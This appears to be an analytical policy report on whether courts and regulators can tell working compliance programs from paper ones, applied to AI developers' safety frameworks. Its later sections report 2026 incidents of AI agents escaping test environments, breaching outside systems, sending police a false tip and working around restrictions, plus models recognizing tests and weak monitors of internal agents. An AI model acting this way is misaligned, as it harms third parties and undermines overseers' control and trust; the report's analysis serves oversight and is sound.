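- In May 2025, under a new administration, the department gave up on a guilty plea. Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. It would hire a compliance consultant, and there would be no monitor.
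- In November 2025, O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe, but concluded that he had no power to refuse.

Prosecutors may have judged Boeing correctly in 2021 despite the missing bolts, because a program can get worse later and a factory can make a dangerous mistake without defrauding anyone. But their monitoring was weak. For three years, the Justice Department relied heavily on Boeing's own reports, and it announced a breach only after a very public accident. An AI regulator would take the same risk if it gave a developer credit for a new safety committee and then waited for its annual letter.

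### When a company has to prove that its program was good

A British jury first considered the "adequate procedures" defense to bribery in *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018). Skansen was a London office-refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth £6 million and planned to pay another £29,000.

A new chief executive at Skansen discovered the scheme, stopped the last payment, dismissed those responsible and reported the company to the police, but prosecutors still charged it. Skansen argued that a small firm working from a single open-plan office didn't need elaborate procedures. It had general policies on honest dealing, several people had to approve each payment, and its contracts banned bribery. But the jury convicted the company, which had no policy written in response to the Bribery Act, nobody in charge of compliance,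 and no records showing that staff had read its existing policies.

Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the reason for this one is unclear. The jurors may have concluded, reasonably, that controls the managing director could get around were not adequate. Or they may have convicted Skansen because it had too little paperwork, in which case a firm with more paperwork and the same weak controls might have been acquitted. The prosecution had little practical effect. Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

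Italian judges give reasons for their decisions, and in one well-known case they took more than a decade to agree. The chairman and managing director of Impregilo, a construction group, changed press releases their staff had drafted, and the final versions misled investors. Under Decree 231, the company could escape liability only if the two men had fraudulently evaded a suitable compliance program.

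A Milan judge acquitted Impregilo in 2009, and an appeal court agreed. In December 2013 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the acquittal. It reasoned that the executives hadn't tricked anyone inside the company, since they had used their own power to change the text. It also reasoned that a program was weak if its supervisors had no say over the final version. The appeal court acquitted the company again, and in a ruling published in 2022 the Court of Cassation let that acquittal stand. This time it emphasized that a judge must ask whether the program looked suitable before the crime and can't treat the crime as proof that it wasn't.

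The same court therefore reached opposite rulings on the same facts. Impregilo's program followed guidelines from the Italian employers' federation, but judges still disagreed about whether it was good enough. An AI developer would have no comparable history of cases to guide the design of its program, and the judges assessing it would have even less guidance.

Italian courts found another program much easier to assess, because they could see its flaw without understanding steelmaking. A fire at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in December 2007. The company had a supervisory body, as the decree requires, but one of its members was the manager responsible for safety, so he was supposed to check his own work. The courts held the program ineffective and fined the company €1 million.

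### The ice cream company whose board never discussed safety

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee the company. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. These cases are very hard to win because a board that had some reporting system and paid attention to it is usually safe, even if the system was poor.

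*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a 2015 outbreak of the bacterium listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream, which killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. Its directors pointed to safety manuals, inspections by regulators and outside auditors, and managers' regular reports on the company's operations.

The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue anyway. Before suing, the shareholder had used a legal right to inspect company records, which showed no board committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no procedure for telling directors about contamination. Managers had received several alarming test results, but the board minutes recorded no discussion of them. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and held that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with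 federal food rules didn't imply that its board was monitoring safety.

The court was deciding only whether the shareholder's allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim, and the parties later settled for $60 million. Even so, the judges looked beyond the manuals and audits and asked who at the top had been watching. They could do that because the question was about conduct, and they could largely answer it from the minutes.

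Shareholders soon used the same approach against Boeing's directors. In September 2021, eight months after prosecutors decided that Boeing needed no monitor, a Delaware judge allowed claims to proceed that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular process for discussing it. The case settled for $237.5 million. The prosecutors were assessing the company after its reforms, so the two decisions don't conflict. But the shareholders had reviewed internal records that neither the public nor the crash victims' families had seen in 2018.

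Delaware made that harder in 2025, when it limited the company records shareholders can inspect mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. At the AI developer, these documents would show whether the directors ever discussed autonomous cyberattacks, but they might not show what happened to the engineer's memo.

### When judges accept the policy as proof

The best evidence of courts mistaking paper programs for working ones comes from American employment law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied 1,024 opinions in federal employment discrimination cases from 1965 through 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as a sign that an employer had not discriminated.

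The researchers built a large sample by searching a legal database that tries to include every federal decision and taking every fiftieth opinion, in date order, from the trial and appeals courts but not the Supreme Court. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of workplace measure, from anti-discrimination policies to employee handbooks and layoff plans.

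They counted a judge as deferring to a measure in three situations:

- The judge used it as evidence in the employer's favor without considering whether it was any good.
- The judge called it adequate while describing facts that plainly showed it wasn't.
- The judge accepted that it was flawed and relied on it anyway.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which uses the same data, gives examples of each. In a 1984 case, an appeals court faulted a dismissed hospital employee for not using the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had been reducing its workforce, although he was the only person it had let go. In a 2000 case, a woman had to report harassment first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The judge acknowledged this but ruled for the employer because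 "any reasonable policy will do".

On average, each opinion in the sample contained 0.40 measures that the judge accepted without real examination, 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate, and 0.20 that the judge examined and found inadequate. Judges therefore accepted nearly half of these measures without real examination, and they found almost half of the ones they did examine inadequate.

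Fewer than half of the unexamined measures may have been bad, since employees' lawyers probably attacked the worst ones hardest. But the failure rate among the examined measures is high enough to make skipping the examination risky. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred. The difference was greatest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be friendlier to employees, so choosing a sympathetic judge may not solve the problem.

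Deference was also more common when the employee had to prove that the employer meant to discriminate than in harassment cases, where Supreme Court decisions had made complaint procedures directly relevant. Edelman and colleagues think that judges rely on visible procedures when they can't observe what they need to know. In their broader theory, personnel managers and lawyers promote certain procedures as good practice, employers adopt them, and judges eventually come to see them as compliance with the law.

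### How far to trust the employment study

The study can't show how often judges got the answer wrong, because nobody investigated whether the employers had discriminated or whether their procedures worked. Judges also mostly decide the arguments that the parties make, so some of what the researchers counted as deference may have been the employee's lawyer failing to challenge a grievance procedure.

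The link between deference and employers' victories has a similar problem. A judge who already found the employee's evidence thin might mention the employer's policy as one more reason to rule against her. The policy would then appear in opinions favoring employers without having caused the result. The researchers controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case and the judge's politics, among other things, but they couldn't measure how strong the evidence was.

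The researchers dealt better with other concerns. Deciding whether a judge gave only lip service to a policy's quality is rather subjective, so they required two coders to agree, and their results were very similar without that category. They also argue that they undercounted deference, because a judge who gave a policy even a minimal look didn't count as deferring to it.

The study's sample of judicial opinions ends in 1999, and most discrimination complaints never produce an opinion. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, also raises the question of when such symbolic measures might work. A court isn't mistaken to trust a grievance procedure that employees can safely use. Still, the study is good evidence that judges often don't check whether a procedure works, and this is its most important finding for a law that would give AI developers credit for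 their oversight programs.

### What pushes the errors in each direction

Courts and prosecutors probably give programs too little credit in some settings and too much in others. The differences between the settings suggest why, but too much varies at once to isolate a single cause.

| Setting | Who decides | Main source of information | Who has to persuade whom | More likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
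| US sentencing | Judge | Court files and the plea deal | The company must show that its program was effective | Too little credit, partly because of the rules |
| US charging decisions | Prosecutors, some with compliance experience | The company's own account, and records they demand | In practice, the company persuades the prosecutor | Either |
| British and Italian defenses | Jury or judge | Evidence at trial | The company must prove its defense | Too little credit |
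| Employment discrimination | Judge, often before trial | Records that each side must hand over | The employee must prove discrimination | Too much credit |
| Delaware oversight suits | Business judge | Board minutes and papers | The shareholder must show bad faith | Too much credit, because the standard is so forgiving |

The explanation that best fits the pattern is who had the burden of proof. Skansen had to prove that its procedures were adequate, so gaps in its records hurt its case. An employee who alleges discrimination has to prove it, so missing evidence weakens her case, and a court can fill the gaps in the employer's favor by relying on a policy that nobody has examined. The exception is the harassment defense, where judges sometimes accepted poor policies even though the employer had the burden of proof.

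Expertise probably helps, but the Boeing case suggests it has limits. The Justice Department has a unit of prosecutors and former defense lawyers with compliance experience, yet the department still chose to rely on Boeing's reports. The FAA's panel, which had specialists and time and conducted 250 interviews, produced the most convincing assessment of the company's safety culture. The panel's access to staff may have mattered as much as its technical knowledge.

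### Which setting an AI case would resemble

The hospitals' negligence claim would look most like an employment discrimination case. A judge without technical training would preside, the hospitals would have to prove carelessness, and it would be hard to observe the central fact of whether the tests were good enough. About half of the employment opinions were rulings on an employer's request to win without a trial. The developer would make the same request and support it with its framework, test records and perhaps a favorable audit.

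The hospitals would have two advantages. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout, and a hospital chain with a $2 billion loss can afford excellent lawyers and technical experts. A family suing over a chatbot's bad medical advice would usually be in a weaker position. The hospitals could also point to an obvious disaster, whereas an employee who sues often has to prove that any wrong took place. If the case reached a jury, hindsight could make even a good program look careless. Nobody knows whether that bias would offset a judge's excessive respect for procedures, and the two would often affect different cases.

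The comparison would change with the program's legal effect. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would bring the case even closer to the employment pattern, since the hospitals would have to rebut the presumption as well as prove their claim. An affirmative defense like Ohio's for cybersecurity would bring it closer to *Skansen*, because the developer would have to open its records and prove that it had complied. A regulator that was only setting a penalty would be in much the same position as the prosecutors in Boeing's case, able to demand documents but strongly tempted to accept the company's own account.

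None of this evidence shows whether courts are accurate enough to make credit worthwhile. In the earlier example of a 60% discount, credit was worthwhile only if a court that accepted 90% of real programs accepted fewer than 36% of paper ones. Nobody has measured either rate. Doing so would require comparing courts' decisions with an independent check of which programs worked, as researchers in Gujarat did with auditors' readings.

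A legislature could help courts tell a working program from a paper one by asking them questions they can answer. Judges assessed ThyssenKrupp's supervisory body and Blue Bell's minutes well because the important facts were who checked whom and who discussed what. They could decide just as easily whether an AI developer's safety chief reported to the person in charge of the launch, or whether the directors had seen the results of the cyberattack tests.

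Companies would soon learn to give the right answers, though. Boeing's board created its safety committee in 2019, more than four years before the panel blew out. If having such a committee reduced damages, AI developers would quickly create them, and having one would no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones. The Justice Department also asks whether compliance staff have ever stopped a deal, which is harder to show with paperwork alone. A court could similarly ask whether an AI developer's safety staff had ever delayed a release against the wishes of the people selling it. It could treat a delay as strong evidence of a working program without treating the absence of one as proof of a sham, since a developer's models may never have given anyone a reason to object.

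## Whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks

Outsiders rarely know whether an AI developer's safety staff have ever delayed a release. They can read the published frameworks and study the few accusations that a developer broke its own, as well as the 2026 incidents in which models did things nobody had asked them to do.

This evidence bears on whether a developer's framework makes any promise that can be checked, whether the developer keeps its promises, and whether keeping them makes a catastrophe less likely. A developer can keep every promise without reducing that risk, like the one in the hospital example that faithfully runs its one-hour tests.

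### What developers promise

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, named a level of AI capability at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown dangers.

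The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Older industries can set numerical limits on risk because they have decades of data on failures, while an AI developer that published such a number today might be making it up. But a company could score 52% just by copying the best existing practice from each part of its rivals' frameworks, so scores below that are harder to excuse.

The missing pause thresholds matter most for liability, because if a developer never says when it would pause, nobody can prove that it failed to pause when it should have.

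The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, also from December 2025, assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of eight experts graded eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral, but the experts who gave the grades were from outside the institute.

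Both assessments came out just before California made frameworks mandatory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, describes the law as letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check what the companies say. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

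Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known framework. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The third version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

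Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but mostly they hadn't. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

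That last argument is serious, and openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But any developer can make the same argument whenever a commitment becomes hard to keep, and this kind of commitment was supposed to withstand competition. If a court had given Anthropic credit in 2025 for its promise to stop, it would have rewarded a commitment that lasted less than three years.

The new version is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a detailed report on the risks of its models every three to six months and invites outsiders to review parts of it. Much of what the public knows about how well the company follows its policy comes from those reports.

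Smaller changes are common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the February report. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to cover fewer kinds of insider theft, about a week before it released the first model subject to that standard. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

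Some of these revisions may be improvements, since a threshold that nobody can measure doesn't protect anyone. SB 53 allows them all. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't need permission. The developer in the hospital example could replace "cyberattack tests lasting several days" with "appropriate cyberattack tests" a week before the launch and then comply fully. A law that rewarded compliance would have to take into account what the framework said before and why it changed.

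### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The White House collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments, using public evidence of what each company had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

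The study measures disclosure better than conduct, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had acted. Companies have good reasons not to publicize how they guard their model weights, so the security scores in particular may be unfair.

Even so, companies that had made the same promises differed greatly in how much evidence they could give of keeping them. The public could therefore learn very little from a company's signature, much as it could not identify the cleaner chemical companies by their membership in the industry's Responsible Care program.

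Promises with dates are easier to check. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul, while Google maintained that it was meeting them. Neither delay is known to have hurt anyone, but both companies missed steps that were entirely within their control.

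### The first accusation under SB 53

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The first prominent accusation that a developer had violated this requirement came about five weeks after it took effect.

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived or worked against its operators, and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

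No public enforcement action seems to have followed. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the attorney general can investigate without announcing it, and a successful case could have brought a fine of at most $1 million.

The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. Either the company's reading was the natural one and it kept its promise, or it had written an unclear commitment and then interpreted it in its own favor when a launch depended on it. An outsider can't easily tell which, and a state official with no record of how OpenAI had used the sentence before would find it almost as hard.

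A rule from contract law could partly remedy ambiguity in safety frameworks. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could tell them to read safety frameworks the same way. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, but also another reason to promise less.

The disputed sentence would be central for the hospitals because their loss came from a model that was good at cyberattacks and worked alone for a long time. A developer that had misjudged how long its model could work alone would also have misjudged which safeguards its framework required.

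### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has examined Anthropic's risk reports more closely than any other outsider has publicly described doing. Its reviews cover the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody can oversee it. That danger has little to do with the hospitals, but the reviews are useful here because they compare what a developer published with what it knew.

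Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too coarse to establish much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had this evidence.

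In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

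In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

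The August sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would still have believed that Anthropic was further from the threshold, and more certain of its position, than it was. This is much less serious than having a program that exists only on paper, because Anthropic had done the analysis and let a critic see it. But it shows how a developer can understate a risk without writing anything false, and nobody outside the company would have known without the private version.

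### How much an invited guest can check

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

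But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible worry and arguably a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Readers must therefore trust METR for much of its conclusion, as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

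The company also controlled what METR could look at. Partway through, it withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check was a promising test of whether the company prioritized safety in practice or mostly in its documents, and METR had not reached any view on that question. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

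Reviewers can have even less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A verifier with a legal right to the evidence would not have to depend on the developer's restraint, and neither would the hospitals' lawyers, who could ask a judge to order the developer to hand over the records.

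Anthropic's own reports can be more damaging to it than anything a reviewer finds. In August it disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. It then raised its earlier assessment of that risk. During those months, anyone who compared the company's framework with its public statements would have concluded that the safeguard was in place. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to admit them all.

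### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. State law requires a developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, so the frameworks are meant to prevent this sort of event.

California officials nevertheless said the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that none of the year's breakouts had clearly met the definition, so a developer could have had several without being required to report any.

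OpenAI's program plainly failed to prevent the hack, but the company's response was better. OpenAI published a technical report, let outsiders investigate, and notified the European Union's AI Office. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that wanted to hide the episode would have done none of this, though silence may not have been realistic once another company's systems had been breached.

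The AI Office, however, judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, says the voluntary investigations into the year's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

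On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million records of model activity for similar cases and notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

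Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, so human error played a part. But Anthropic also reported that when its researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still went ahead. A developer's safeguards have to work even when its staff or contractors make mistakes, since some mistakes are inevitable.

### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

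On July 18, an Anthropic model visiting web pages as part of an automated test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police had not known about it until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had acted on it. The department still called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

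Most of that delay was in detection. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and then about nine to report it. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents runs from discovery, so Anthropic would have met it even if this had been such an incident. A rule of that kind measures only how quickly a developer reports an incident after discovering it. It doesn't reward careful monitoring, and a developer that monitors poorly would find less to report and miss fewer deadlines.

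The written rules also failed in a familiar way, by leaving out the action that caused the problem. Anthropic had apparently thought hard about the risks and told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms.

The tip was one of several unintended actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In most of them, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved government websites, and Anthropic informed the White House and each agency. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

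That suspension is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favor. Companies rarely stop useful work for a program that exists only on paper, and federal prosecutors ask about this kind of decision when they assess a program. The company's other assurance, that its new tools blocked every known case, is weaker because tools built after an incident should be able to catch it.

Three more episodes from 2026, which Fischer and Presta, Hoefer and Bot Mutiny describe, show a similar mixture.

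| Incident | What went badly | What went better |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system | OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox | It apologized and said it should have shared its early findings |
| Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a security test | Google told the public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked | By Google's account, the model stopped each time |
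| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site | It did so in both May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government, which had processed none of them |

These incidents can count as a program failing or working, depending on which part of the program a law is meant to reward. Prevention failed every time. Detection was slow in at least the Philadelphia case. Disclosure ranged from prompt and detailed to grudging, sometimes within the same company. A single certificate that a developer "follows its framework" would hide these differences, whereas a penalty reduction for reporting could reward good disclosure alone.

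Ranking the companies by these incidents would be misleading. Anthropic's list is long partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found, while a developer that never looked would appear safer. The public learned of the year's incidents from developers, independent researchers, government testers and the companies whose systems were breached, and nobody knows how many incidents they all missed.

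### Why a clean record proves so little

In the earlier invented example, a real program left a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and one that existed only on paper left 5%. The chance of getting through five years safely is therefore 90% with the real program and 77% with the paper one. If a developer does everything it promised and has no serious incident for five years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think there is a 54% chance that its program is real. It would take about 95 safe years to become 95% confident.

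Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall, and bribery, though hidden, usually involves payments that can be traced. Severe AI harms are much rarer, and each new model has different abilities from the last, so even a long safe record would mostly cover products that are no longer in use.

Near-misses could provide more data, as they do in aviation, and would help show which safeguards fail most often. But they would be a poor basis for comparing developers, at least until every developer searches equally hard for near-misses and reports them by the same rules.

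### Tests that a model may recognize

Developers have little history to learn from, so they depend heavily on tests, which are still immature. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish the strongest models, which all score near the top, so a developer can keep its promise to run such a test and learn almost nothing from it. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic's best tests of whether a model can automate research had become too easy in this way by August.

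A worse problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best model did far better than chance but slightly worse than people. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

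A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave better because of it, but the possibility makes a good result hard to interpret. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its own August assessment, where it concedes that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

Making tests more realistic carries its own risk. Models have more trouble telling a test from real work when it uses the live internet, but that access also let an invented murder tip reach the Philadelphia police. Anthropic made its tests safer for the public by cutting off that access, but quite possibly made them less informative.

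Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. The cars passed for years before researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it. The developer could then run every promised test, record the results honestly, show them to an auditor, and still release the model that attacked the hospitals. The nearest equivalent to measuring emissions on the road is monitoring what models do in real use, and a developer that stopped monitoring at release would have no evidence of that behavior.
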